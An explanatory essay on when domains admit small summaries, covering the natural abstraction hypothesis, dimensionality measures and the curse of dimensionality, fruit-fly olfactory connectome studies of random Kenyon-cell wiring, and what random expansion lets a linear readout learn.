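# Domains without low-dimensional structure and the limits of learned abstraction

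## What it means for a domain to abstract well

Abstraction replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that still supports useful predictions. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold a lorry can treat the bridge as a few beams of known stiffness and ignore the atoms in the steel without losing anything relevant. A domain abstracts well when a summary much smaller than the system keeps the information that matters for predicting things far from that system. Machines, gases and planets abstract well in this sense, but smell, the course of a human life and moral judgement may not.

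The difference matters to any learner, animal or artificial. A learner can apply concepts that rest on a few quantities to new cases, but in a domain without such quantities it may have to store cases more or less one by one. The difference also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People state their goals in terms of trees, cars and other people. If an AI system divides the world into different objects, a goal in human terms may have no clear counterpart inside it.

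### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out an optimistic view of the matter in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth's hypothesis consists of three claims, each with its own kind of test:

- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away. To test this, a researcher would run a detailed simulation of something realistic and measure how many dimensions the information at a distance has.
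- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. The same simulation would serve, with the further question of whether people recognise the summaries that come out of it.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Here the researcher would train systems in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, and look for those abstractions inside them.

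Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Convergence is more mathematical, and he hopes for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments.

The main informal argument for abstractability comes from the success of science. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, from the wetness of the snow to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. In the slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth argues that something like this must hold fairly often, or science could not work as it does. One weakness of the argument is that its examples come from fields where researchers have already found a small set of variables that works. A field where nobody has found one would be evidence against abstractability.

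In an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (*15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), Wentworth cites how fast children learn words as evidence for convergence. An image of b bits can take 2^b different forms. A classifier for "apple" answers yes or no to each form, so there are 2^(2^b) possible classifiers. One labelled example rules out half of them at best, so a learner without prior expectations needs about 2^b examples. For an ordinary image file, b runs into the millions, yet a baby needs only one or two apples to learn the word. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word, and natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from.

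The count shows that learners need such expectations, but not that they all have the same ones, and learners can perform well without sharing them. As Wentworth concedes in the interview, a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt everything on the way out, and behave optimally even though its internal activity looked like noise. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) separates abstractability from convergence for a related reason. Learners that face similar data under similar pressures may form the same concepts even if those concepts don't summarize what matters far away, and an agent that relied mainly on smell might form different ones.

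### Information at a distance

Wentworth's earlier post *Anatomy of a Gear* uses a gear in a gearbox to show what "relevant far away" means. Describing the velocities alone of a gear's n atoms takes 3n numbers. Neighbouring atoms jostle one another, so their motions correlate, but the correlation dies out over a short distance. Measuring every atom in one small patch of metal would therefore reveal almost nothing about a patch on the far side of the gear except its average motion. The first patch's average motion gives the speed at which the whole gear turns, and that speed constrains the average motion of every other patch and of the other gears.

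A single number thus contains all the information that passes from one part of the gearbox to another. That number is the rotation speed if we want to predict how fast the other gears turn, or the rotation angle if we want to predict where their teeth are.

In symbols, let X be the full state of the gear, Y the state of something far away, and f(X) the summary. The summary is sufficient when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

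that is, when someone who knows the angle would not improve a prediction of Y by learning the position of every atom as well. Wentworth's later work recasts such summaries as natural latents, hidden variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover when any one part is missing.

Much of the information about a system is lost with distance. The system can be pictured inside a series of nested closed shells, where anything within a shell can affect the outside only through that shell. Information about the interior has to cross every shell, and noise at each crossing can destroy some of it, which later crossings cannot restore. Wentworth's telephone theorem says that, over a long distance, the only information that stays relevant is information that the crossings conserve arbitrarily close to perfectly. Balls that bounce without friction in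 a sealed box are a simple case. The slightest uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision until no usable information about the positions remains. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and these three quantities are the abstraction behind the ideal gas law.

The theorem does not limit how much information a channel may conserve. Filan gave the example of a house with a directional antenna that beams out an episode of *The Simpsons*. Wentworth agreed that only the air in a cone leading away from the house would share the episode's information. A large amount of detail can therefore survive over a long distance. Abstractability is the separate hypothesis that the surviving information is usually small.

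A summary also suffices only for some questions. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a closed water bottle, and a loose lid adds at most six more, far fewer than the number of molecules in the bottle. But these numbers don't help predict the sound the bottle makes when struck, because the sound depends on how all its small parts vibrate. The motion of cloth often has no short summary at all. A chemist can describe a well-mixed liquid with a few concentrations, but describing a layer of oil on water takes more numbers, unless the chemist asks less detailed questions.

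Some things abstract well because people designed them to. Engineers design a resistor so that the rest of the circuit responds only to its resistance and the current through it, regardless of the resistor's orientation. *Anatomy of a Gear* contrasts this with blacksmithing before iron came in standard grades. The metal varied between suppliers, so a smith had to know how each supplier made it or accept uneven results.

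### Four properties that go by one name

Writers use "low-dimensional" for at least four properties.

| Property | Definition | A case that has it | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known layout | A neighbour relation among the input channels, available before learning starts; also called the topology of the inputs | The pixels of a photograph | The columns of a spreadsheet |
| Low intrinsic dimension | A small number of independent quantities is enough to locate a data point among the data that actually occur | Sensor readings from an engine that someone cranks slowly by hand | Random static on a screen |
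| Small sufficient summary | A few quantities keep all the information that a system carries about things far from it | Gas in a sealed box | An antenna broadcasting a television episode |
| Short rule | A description of a concept with far fewer parameters than there are cases it decides | "More than half of the pixels are white" | A telephone directory |

Random static has a known layout and high intrinsic dimension. Each pixel has neighbours but varies independently of them, so describing a million pixels takes a million numbers. Intrinsic dimension can also be high when neighbours influence one another. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct data in which each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours in a given graph, but which do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

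The engine is the opposite case. Suppose forty sensors measure the positions of its moving parts, and the crank angle determines all forty readings. That angle alone then specifies each data point. But if the readings arrive as forty columns in arbitrary order, a learner cannot tell in advance which sensors are next to each other.

Gas in a box has a small sufficient summary but an enormous intrinsic dimension, since each molecule adds six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Low intrinsic dimension without a small summary is harder to find, because the few quantities that locate the system's state are themselves a summary of it. But a few quantities can contain a lot of information if the prediction needs many digits of each. Two angles and two speeds fix the state of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), but a forecast of where it will swing an hour from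 now would need those four numbers to extreme precision.

A short rule is a property of a concept, whereas the other three properties describe the things the concept sorts. The ten digits of a telephone number determine whose phone will ring, so a call has a small sufficient summary. But no short rule turns the digits into the subscriber's name, so memorising half of the directory hardly helps anyone guess the other half. The reverse is true of "more than half of the pixels are white", where one threshold sorts every possible screen of static, however many dimensions the static has.

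A learner can do well on its training cases even where no short rule exists. Filan mentions in the interview that neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random class labels, though this takes somewhat longer than with real pictures. A perfect training score is therefore poor evidence that the learner has found a rule, and only testing it on new cases can show whether it has.

### Measuring dimension

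Researchers have to estimate the dimension of real data from samples, and in neuroscience a common tool is the participation ratio. It begins with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a variance, λ₁, λ₂ and so forth. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

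PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²).

Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. Three equal variances of 1 give 3² / 3 = 3. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that D equal variances, with all other variances zero, give exactly D. Adding a direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio, but it would raise a plain count of the directions in use by one. The ratio in effect counts directions by weighting each one by its share of the variation.

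That weighting means the ratio can come out too low as a measure of intrinsic dimension. In a flat cloud of points with variances 8, 1 and 1, three independent numbers are necessary to locate a point, and the ratio is 1.5. Small samples push it down further. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the value that an experimenter gets from P stimuli and Q recorded neurons:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

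With a true value of 50, 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the experimenter would report about 29. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator largely removes this bias. Older figures from small recordings may be too low.

Curvature has the opposite effect and can raise the participation ratio above the intrinsic dimension. Take points spread evenly around a circle. One angle θ locates each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The coordinates cos θ and sin θ have equal variances of ½, so the participation ratio is 2. Now add the coordinates cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 2 to 5, which turns the circle into a closed curve in ten dimensions. All ten coordinates have variance ½ and none correlates with another, so the ratio is 5² / 2.5 = 10, although one angle still locates each point. The ratio is a linear measure of how many straight directions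 the data spread into, and a curve can spread into any number of them.

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the number of straight directions the embedding dimension and the number of independent variables the intrinsic dimension. The two can differ widely in the same recording. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, cites recordings from more than a hundred grid cells, which track a rat's position. Their activity lay mostly within about six straight dimensions, and within those six it stayed on a doughnut-shaped surface, where two numbers specify a point.

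Larger gaps are possible in theory. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) analyses populations in which each neuron responds most to one preferred value of a stimulus and less to values further away, a common arrangement in the brain. For a stimulus with one feature, the number of straight directions needed is inversely proportional to the width of the neurons' response. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and a population tuned to eight features can need more than 600,000 straight directions to account for 95% of the variance.

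Other estimators can account for curvature, but most of them infer the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) explain that these methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, and that they generally fail above about ten dimensions. Their method looks at small neighbourhoods that are nearly flat. They tested it on an artificial network that had learned to respond in the direction of a stimulus, where two variables, the time within the trial and the angle of the response, should be enough to specify the network's state. A linear method estimated seven dimensions, and theirs estimated 2.35.

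### Why dimension governs how much data a learner needs

Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality, and it affects nearly every learner in a high-dimensional space. If a learner needs an example near every possible case, with 10 points along each axis, it needs 10 × 10 = 100 examples in two dimensions and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, in ten dimensions. *Cursive* (2026) gives a figure of 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred dimensions at the same spacing. In general, covering a unit region of d dimensions at spacing ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d examples.

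Measuring more features of each example can make a classifier worse. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) considers a program that must tell cars from bicycles using five training pictures of each. As the programmer adds features, a flat boundary eventually separates the ten pictures perfectly. But the density of examples in the feature space falls exponentially, and the boundary may reflect only coincidences in those ten pictures.

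These numbers apply to a learner that assumes almost nothing, and even mild assumptions reduce them a great deal. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a worst-case requirement of about (1/ε)^(1 + d/2r) examples for estimating a probability distribution, where r is larger for smoother distributions. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is a million examples for r = 1 and a hundred for r = 5, ignoring constants. For any fixed smoothness, the requirement still grows exponentially with d.

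Each of the four properties offers another way to avoid the curse of dimensionality. If the data have low intrinsic dimension, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with that dimension rather than with the number of inputs, so forty readings that depend on one crank angle are no harder to cover than a line. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (2023) gives this as one possible explanation for the success of deep learning on images, but notes that a full theory is still missing. A known layout lets the learner start with small groups of neighbouring inputs and ignore most combinations of distant ones. A small sufficient summary lets it predict from a few quantities and ignore the rest of the system. A short rule has few parameters, so a modest number of examples is enough to fit them.

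However, the learner has to find the structure or be given it. *Introduction to Machine Learning* observes that knowledge of a low-dimensional structure does not come with the data. Sometimes an analyst can infer it, or an expert who knows how the data arose can supply it. The designers of an image classifier know how a camera arranges its pixels and can build that arrangement in from the start, but nobody has an equally obvious arrangement to build in for odours.

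## How the fruit fly's smell circuit is wired

An insect brain might have a built-in arrangement of odours, and researchers can look for one in the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Several teams have reconstructed the fly's connectome, a wiring diagram made by tracing neurons and their synapses through electron-microscope images. Most of the debate concerns one stage of the smell pathway, where about fifty channels connect to about 2,000 cells.

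### From molecule to memory

An odour molecule first binds to receptors on sensory neurons in the antennae and in a smaller pair of organs near the mouth. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* puts the number of these neurons at about 1,200 on each side. The fly's genome contains 75 olfactory receptor genes, according to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, and each neuron in the antennae uses one or two of them. A receptor often responds to a family of molecules. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports, for example, that neurons with the receptor Or22a respond to various ethyl esters and those with Ir75b respond to shorter-chain acids.

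Neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a cluster of nerve endings at the front of the brain. Published counts range from about 50 to 54 glomeruli. An odour therefore enters the brain as a list of about fifty activity levels, one per glomerulus.

About 150 projection neurons on each side carry these signals deeper into the brain. In *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, Feng Li and colleagues (2020) counted 126 with substantial connections in the calyx, the main input region of the mushroom body. The mushroom body links smells to reward and punishment. The projection neurons also send a branch to the lateral horn, which controls innate responses to odours.

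The number of cells rises sharply in the mushroom body. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) reports between 1,761 and 2,406 Kenyon cells with smell input in each of seven brain hemispheres from four flies. A Kenyon cell has about five claw-shaped endings, and each claw wraps around one bouton, a swelling on a projection neuron's fibre. The cell fires only when several of its inputs are active together. One large inhibitory neuron dampens all the Kenyon cells, so an odour activates only about 5% of them, or roughly 100 out of 2,000.

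The number of cells then falls again, as the Kenyon cells of one mushroom body pass their signals to about 44 output neurons. These neurons influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. Dopamine neurons respond to reward or punishment and change the connections between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons. Those connections probably store much of what a fly learns about smells.

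This one-way description leaves out much of the feedback. Lazar and Zhou (2026), in *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic*, point out that more than 70 types of local neuron link the glomeruli to one another, so projection neurons don't simply relay the sensory neurons' signals.

### Neighbours in the eye

In the fly's visual system, by contrast, the first layers consist of columns of cells, and adjacent columns process adjacent points in the field of view. This preserves the eye's layout in the brain, and later cells depend on it. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes cells called T4 and T5, which respond to motion in one direction and receive inputs from different types of neuron at different positions along their branches. A cell can tell leftward from rightward motion only if its inputs come from fixed positions relative to one another.

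The visual wiring has irregularities too. *Imprecision in Vision* (2026) shows that a single column cell can have uniform connections with one type of partner and patchy connections with another. But the overall arrangement of columns is easy to see.

Glomeruli also have fixed positions, and anatomists can identify the same glomerulus in every fly. If the next stage worked like the visual system, each Kenyon cell would receive input from a group of related glomeruli, and similar Kenyon cells would draw on overlapping groups.

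### Two hundred traced cells

Caron, Ruta and colleagues looked for such groups in *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2013). They chose one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and applied dye at its claws. The dye travelled backwards along the projection neurons, showing which glomeruli supplied the cell. The method worked for about half of each cell's claws.

Caron and colleagues used principal component analysis to test for order in the connections. The data form a table with a row for each Kenyon cell and a column for each glomerulus. If many cells received input from similar combinations of glomeruli, the first few components would account for more of the variance in the real table than in tables with shuffled connections. They found no such excess and concluded that each Kenyon cell receives input from an "apparently random" combination of glomeruli.

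The phrase referred to the combinations. Some glomeruli clearly supplied more Kenyon cells than others. The wiring resembled drawing balls from a bag that holds more of some colours than others, where one draw does not help predict the next. In Senge's comparison, the best-connected glomerulus reaches about 17 times as many Kenyon cells as the worst-connected one, and the ranking is similar from fly to fly, with a median correlation of 0.86 between animals.

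No two of the 200 cells had the same combination of inputs, but this is limited evidence that the wiring is random. There are more than two million ways to choose five glomeruli out of 51, so exact matches would be rare even if the wiring were moderately biased.

Other early work supported the same conclusion. Recordings from 23 Kenyon cells in 27 flies found only two with identical responses. A complete map of the fly larva's mushroom body, which has only about 100 Kenyon cells on each side, also showed no preferred combinations of inputs. These studies ruled out a fixed wiring plan that repeats from fly to fly, but they could have missed weaker biases.

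### Food channels that meet too often

In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) had far more data from a single adult female. They traced the inputs to 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells, about 62% of the claws on the right side of the brain. For each pair of glomeruli, they measured how often a Kenyon cell with input from one also had input from the other, and compared that frequency with those in 10,000 shuffled networks.

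A group of channels, nearly all of which respond mainly to food odours, connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. The group supplied 1,916 claws, compared with an average of about 1,422 in the shuffled networks, a difference of nearly 14 standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues found a similar group when they applied the same analysis to the hemibrain, a partial connectome from another female.

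The anatomy may explain the excess. Fibres from the food channels end close together, in parts of the calyx where certain Kenyon cells also have their claws, so the boutons within reach of those claws are mostly food boutons. Kenyon cells also wrap more claws around each food bouton than around other boutons.

### How the shuffle changes the verdict

A shuffled network keeps some features of the real brain and randomises the rest, so "random" always means random given the features kept. Zheng and colleagues compared the real wiring with four kinds of shuffled network.

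| Shuffle | What it preserves | The food group in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random glomerulus | Claws per Kenyon cell; every glomerulus is equally likely | Stands out most |
| Random bouton | Claws per Kenyon cell and boutons per glomerulus | Stands out strongly |
| Random claw | The same, plus the number of claws on each bouton | Stands out less |
| Local random | Claws per Kenyon cell and the positions of claws and boutons; each claw connects to one of its five nearest boutons | No longer stands out |

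The unequal frequencies explain part of the difference. If 51 glomeruli supplied the claws equally, each would supply about 2%. Two glomeruli that each supply 4% will connect to the same cell about four times as often as two that each supply 2%, even if every claw connects independently. They will therefore share cells much more often than in a shuffle that gives all glomeruli the same chance, but no more often than in one that preserves the real frequencies.

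Position explains most of what remains. The local shuffle gave the food group about 1,891 claws on average, close to the 1,916 in the real brain. So Kenyon cells may connect almost at random with whatever is near them, while the territories where they and the projection neurons grow follow a plan.

Whether this counts as structure depends on the question. A developmental researcher asking whether particular cells preferentially connect to each other needs the local shuffle, and will find little sign that they do. But an output neuron receives the same surplus of food combinations whatever caused it, so a researcher asking what information the Kenyon cells receive needs one of the looser comparisons. The choice of comparison may also explain a disagreement over the hemibrain. Li and colleagues called the departure from randomness modest, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this was because Li's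 first comparison already included the unequal frequencies.

A looser shuffle can also hide structure. In *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,745 Kenyon cells in the hemibrain by class. The three main classes, γ, α′/β′ and α/β, are named after the lobes where their fibres end. Cheng and colleagues used a shuffle that preserved the number of connections on each bouton, and tested whether a glomerulus supplied a given class more or less than the shuffle predicted.

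Of 52 glomeruli, 36 had a clear surplus or deficit of connections with γ cells, 39 with α/β cells and 19 with α′/β′ cells. The α/β cells received mostly food signals. The γ cells received a broad mixture and were the main target of a group of channels, some of them sensitive to pheromones. This group's preference for γ cells disappeared when Cheng and colleagues used the random bouton or random glomerulus shuffle, because those shuffles don't account for differences in how many claws each bouton connects to.

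The scores for γ and α/β cells had a strong negative correlation (−0.96). This is partly because the total for each bouton is fixed, so a surplus in one large class has to appear as a deficit elsewhere. The number of glomeruli with a preference is therefore better evidence of structure than the correlation.

More recent connectomes support a real but limited departure from chance. Senge used a strict shuffle that preserves the number of Kenyon cells each glomerulus reaches and the number of inputs to each Kenyon cell. Six of the seven hemispheres still had pairings that differed from the shuffled ones. The seventh, the hemibrain, also differed once Senge excluded single-synapse connections.

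This departure from random wiring seems to make little difference to how well simulated circuits perform. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, replaced the real connections between projection neurons and Kenyon cells with random ones in a model that learned 60 odours. Performance did not clearly differ in 99% of the 200 parameter settings. However, Zheng and colleagues found that their simulated circuit distinguished odours less well than a fully random one, except when all the activity ran through the channels that meet more often than chance predicts. These models greatly simplify the cells, and the effect on a living fly's memory is still unknown.

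*Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2025) describes connections that are random at the level of single cells, although some types of projection neuron connect up to 15 times as often as others. Lazar and Zhou's review describes the wiring as "largely random", which is compatible with these biases. A Kenyon cell's class and position help predict its inputs but do not determine them.

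### Why a small sample looks random

Cheng and colleagues also tested how many cells it takes to detect the structure. They drew random subsets of the hemibrain's Kenyon cells and repeated the principal component test on each class. The preferences became detectable with about 80 α/β cells, or about 100 cells in either of the other classes, provided the connections were nearly complete. With only half the connections, even the full set of γ cells looked random.

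Caron and colleagues' data covered 200 cells from all three classes and about half of each cell's claws. When Cheng and colleagues reduced the hemibrain data to that size, it consistently looked random. When Zheng and colleagues did the same with their own data, the food group no longer appeared.

Missing claws make structure much harder to detect, because the evidence for it lies in which glomeruli connect to the same cell. Six claws form 15 pairs, but three claws form only 3, so a researcher who traces half the claws loses four fifths of the pairs. Two hundred cells with three known claws each yield 600 pairs, or roughly one for every two of the 1,275 possible pairings among 51 glomeruli. Zheng and colleagues' data contain more than ten observations for each possible pairing.

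Incomplete data may also explain why Zheng and colleagues saw almost no structure in the inputs to γ cells, while Cheng and colleagues saw a good deal. The γ cells in the hemibrain had nearly twice as many claws with identified smell inputs as those in Zheng's data. When Cheng and colleagues thinned the hemibrain data to match, the extra correlation among the non-food channels largely disappeared, but most of the γ cells' preferences for particular glomeruli remained.

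### Kenyon cells that serve vision

About 8% of the fly's Kenyon cells receive mainly visual input. In *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues (2024) traced the inputs to the larger of two groups of these cells, which has 147 cells in the left hemisphere. Each cell had zero to seven visual inputs, with a median of three. Some inputs came directly from the visual areas and others through local interneurons.

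Ganguly and colleagues found no preferred combinations with either the principal component test or Zheng's pairwise analysis. They also compared the two sides of the brain. Fifteen of the 147 cells on the left had a counterpart on the right with the same set of inputs, no more than independent random wiring would produce.

The tests could detect order, since they found the regular connections from smell receptor neurons to projection neurons and a smaller amount of structure in the inputs to the α/β and α′/β′ cells. As with Caron's data, however, the sample was small (147 cells with about three inputs each), and the tests could have missed a weak bias in the visual wiring.

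Random combinations do not make the visual input especially varied. A few visual neurons supply a large share of the connections, and they are mostly the same ones on both sides of the brain. Ganguly and colleagues calculated a participation ratio of 9.1 for the input currents to these cells, compared with 15.4 for a comparable group of smell cells, although there were more visual channels than smell channels.

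### What random wiring implies about smell

The random wiring doesn't necessarily mean that smell has no layout. Vision has a layout, and the visual system preserves the neighbour relations of the eye, yet the visual Kenyon cells in the mushroom body combine visual signals at random. The mushroom body might therefore not preserve neighbour relations between smell channels even if they existed.

One possible reply is that the signals have lost most of their spatial layout by the time they reach the mushroom body. Ganguly and colleagues found no column cells among the direct inputs, only neurons that each cover a large part of the field of view. Those from the medulla, one of the visual areas, had a median field nearly six times the median for all such neurons from that area. When each channel covers much of the scene, it hardly matters which channels are neighbours. On this view, random wiring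 would still be evidence about the signals that reach the mushroom body, but not about the sense they come from.

Some of the layout remains, though the reply has some force. The most strongly connected medulla neurons mainly cover the lower part of the view, while those from another area, the lobula, mainly cover the upper part. Some of the interneurons also relay signals from cells whose small fields together tile the scene. The Kenyon cells combine all of these inputs at random too.

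The smell pathway gives a second reason for doubt. The projection neurons that connect almost at random in the mushroom body connect much more regularly in the lateral horn. Any relations among the smell channels are the same in both places, so the difference more likely reflects what each region does with the signals. The lateral horn supports innate responses to particular odours, while the mushroom body has to attach new meanings to arbitrary combinations of channels. Random wiring could suit that task whether or not the channels have a layout.

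The wiring contains one sign of built-in order. The food channels end near one another, and Cheng and colleagues found that many respond most strongly to the same kind of molecule, short-chain esters. The preferences also seem to be inherited. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of mutant flies without normal smell co-receptors, in which each class of Kenyon cell still received input from the glomeruli in similar proportions. A grouping that exists before learning is a step towards a known layout, but this one only sorts the channels into a few broad groups. In an image, each pixel has particular neighbours, which have their own neighbours, forming a chain across the whole image. Nobody has found a comparable chain among the glomeruli in the wiring of the Kenyon cells.

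## What a random expansion can and cannot learn

An animal has far fewer kinds of odour receptor than there are kinds of odour molecule, so its receptors must compress a large space of odours into a few dozen signals. The animal must then learn which odours lead to food or danger, often with no rule for predicting this in advance. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2022) proposes that disorder helps with both compression and learning. Irregular receptor sensitivities compress the odours, and irregular wiring then spreads the result over many cells, which makes learning easier.

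### How a few receptors cover many molecules

A natural odour contains only a tiny fraction of the molecules that exist; food odours typically contain between 3 and 40. Suppose there are N kinds of molecule and no odour contains more than K of them. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements, shows that about K log N sensors can keep complete information about every odour if each sensor responds to the molecules with random strengths. For K = 5, that is about 35 sensors for 1,000 molecules and about 46 for 10,000. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but the number of sensors needed still grows slowly as N increases.

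The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose K molecules out of N, of which there are at most N^K. Each random sensor adds up the molecules with different weights, so each new reading rules out a large share of the wrong choices that fitted the earlier readings. If each reading leaves the same fraction of them, the number of readings needed grows with log(N^K), which equals K log N. A sensor for a single molecule would respond to very few odours and would rule out very little.

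In one sense these odours have a low intrinsic dimension, because five concentrations specify a mixture once its five molecules are known. But there are about 122 million ways to choose five molecules from 110, and each choice has its own five axes, so no short list of quantities describes all the odours.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the idea on the firing rates of 24 of the fly's receptor types in response to 110 odorants. They simulated mixtures by adding up the responses to the ingredients, a reasonable approximation as long as the receptors are not saturated. They then used a decoding algorithm to estimate the concentration of every ingredient from the 24 firing rates. The estimates were almost perfect for 67% of mixtures with up to five ingredients. Ideal random receptors did only slightly better, while hypothetical receptors that each responded to just five odorants did much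 worse. Shuffling the table of responses made no difference, so performance depended on the overall spread of responses rather than on which receptor detected which molecule. The fly's receptors provide the information needed to decode mixtures this way, although the fly probably doesn't do so.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a larger set of receptors with the same statistics and compared the distance between two mixtures with the distance between the receptors' responses to them. Adding order, in the form of stronger correlations between receptors, distorted these distances more. Two receptors with similar sensitivities partly repeat each other's measurement, which leaves fewer independent measurements.

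At this stage, the useful disorder is in what the receptors detect, while their neurons connect in an orderly way. John (2026), in *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species*, describes models that Harvard researchers trained to transmit as much information as possible about odours. The models began with random connections but developed the orderly arrangement that most animals share: broadly sensitive receptors, one receptor type per neuron, and one receptor type per glomerulus. Any argument for random wiring further into the brain therefore needs a basis other than the amount of information transmitted.

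### From fifty channels to two thousand cells

That case rests on learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues labelled simulated mixtures "appetitive" or "aversive" at random and trained a linear readout to tell them apart. A linear readout multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. When the readout used the receptor signals directly, its accuracy soon fell to near chance as the number of mixtures grew, even though those signals contained almost complete information about the ingredients.

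The mushroom body adds a stage before the readout. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, treat it as an algorithm, which in the fly's case runs as follows:

1. *Expand.* Each Kenyon cell adds up the activity of a few randomly chosen channels.
2. *Sparsify.* Inhibition silences all but the most active cells. An active cell counts as 1 and a silent cell as 0.
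3. *Read out.* An output neuron takes a weighted sum of the active cells. Learning changes these weights and leaves the random connections alone.

In a network of 2,000 cells, each cell receives input from seven of fifty channels, chosen at random, and each channel is either on or off. (Seven is an older estimate; the connectomes show about five claws per cell.) An odour that turns on 12 channels gives each cell 7 × 12/50, or about 1.7, active inputs on average. By chance, about 95 cells receive at least four, so if inhibition sets the threshold at four, just under 5% of the cells respond.

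Now present a second odour that also turns on 12 channels. The number of active cells the two odours share depends on how many channels they share:

| Channels in common (of 12) | Active cells in common (of about 95) |
|---|---|
| 11 (92%) | 70 (73%) |
| 9 (75%) | 39 (41%) |
| 6 (50%) | 16 (17%) |
| 3 (25%) | 4 (4%) |

Suppose every cell starts with a weight of 1 in favour of approaching, and a shock during the first odour reduces the weights of the 95 cells it activates to 0. The fly's tendency to approach that odour disappears after one trial. Its tendency to approach an odour that shares 11 channels with the first falls by 73%, but for an odour that shares six, the drop is only 17%. If the weights were attached directly to the channels, these reductions would be 92% and 50%.

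### A problem that no weights on the channels can solve

The threshold is essential to the expansion. Without it, each cell would be a plain sum of channels, so any weighted sum of the two thousand cells could be rewritten as a weighted sum of the fifty channels.

Exclusive-or is the standard example of what the threshold adds. Suppose a fly should avoid an odour if channel P or channel Q is on, but not if both are on or both are off. A readout with weights p and q has to exceed its threshold t in the right cases, which gives four conditions:

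- neither channel on: 0 ≤ t
- only P on: p > t
- only Q on: q > t
- both on: p + q ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives p + q > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so p + q is greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights can work.

One extra cell that fires only when both channels are on solves the problem. P and Q each have a weight of 1, the extra cell has a weight of −2, and the readout has a threshold of ½. The weighted sum is 0 when neither channel is on, 1 when only one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on.

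A random expansion contains such cells by chance. In the example with 2,000 cells, suppose ten other channels stay on throughout and a cell still needs four active inputs to fire. About 20 cells receive P and exactly three of the ten, but not Q, so they fire whenever P is on. Another 20 or so receive Q and exactly three of the ten, but not P, so they fire whenever Q is on. About eight cells receive P, Q and exactly two of the ten, so they fire only when P and Q are both on. A readout can give the P cells and the Q cells a weight of 1, the eight joint cells a weight of −5, and all other cells a weight of 0. With these counts, the weighted sum is 20 when only one of P and Q is on and 0 when neither or both are on, so any threshold between 0 and 20 gives the right answer.

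### How many arbitrary associations fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many arbitrary labels a linear readout can handle. A readout with N adjustable weights can divide P patterns into two groups in

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The count assumes that the patterns have no special alignment, such as three points on one line. There are 2^P conceivable ways to label the patterns. In the exclusive-or problem, two weights and an adjustable threshold make N = 3, and there are four patterns. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 conceivable labellings. The two that remain out of reach are exclusive-or and its opposite.

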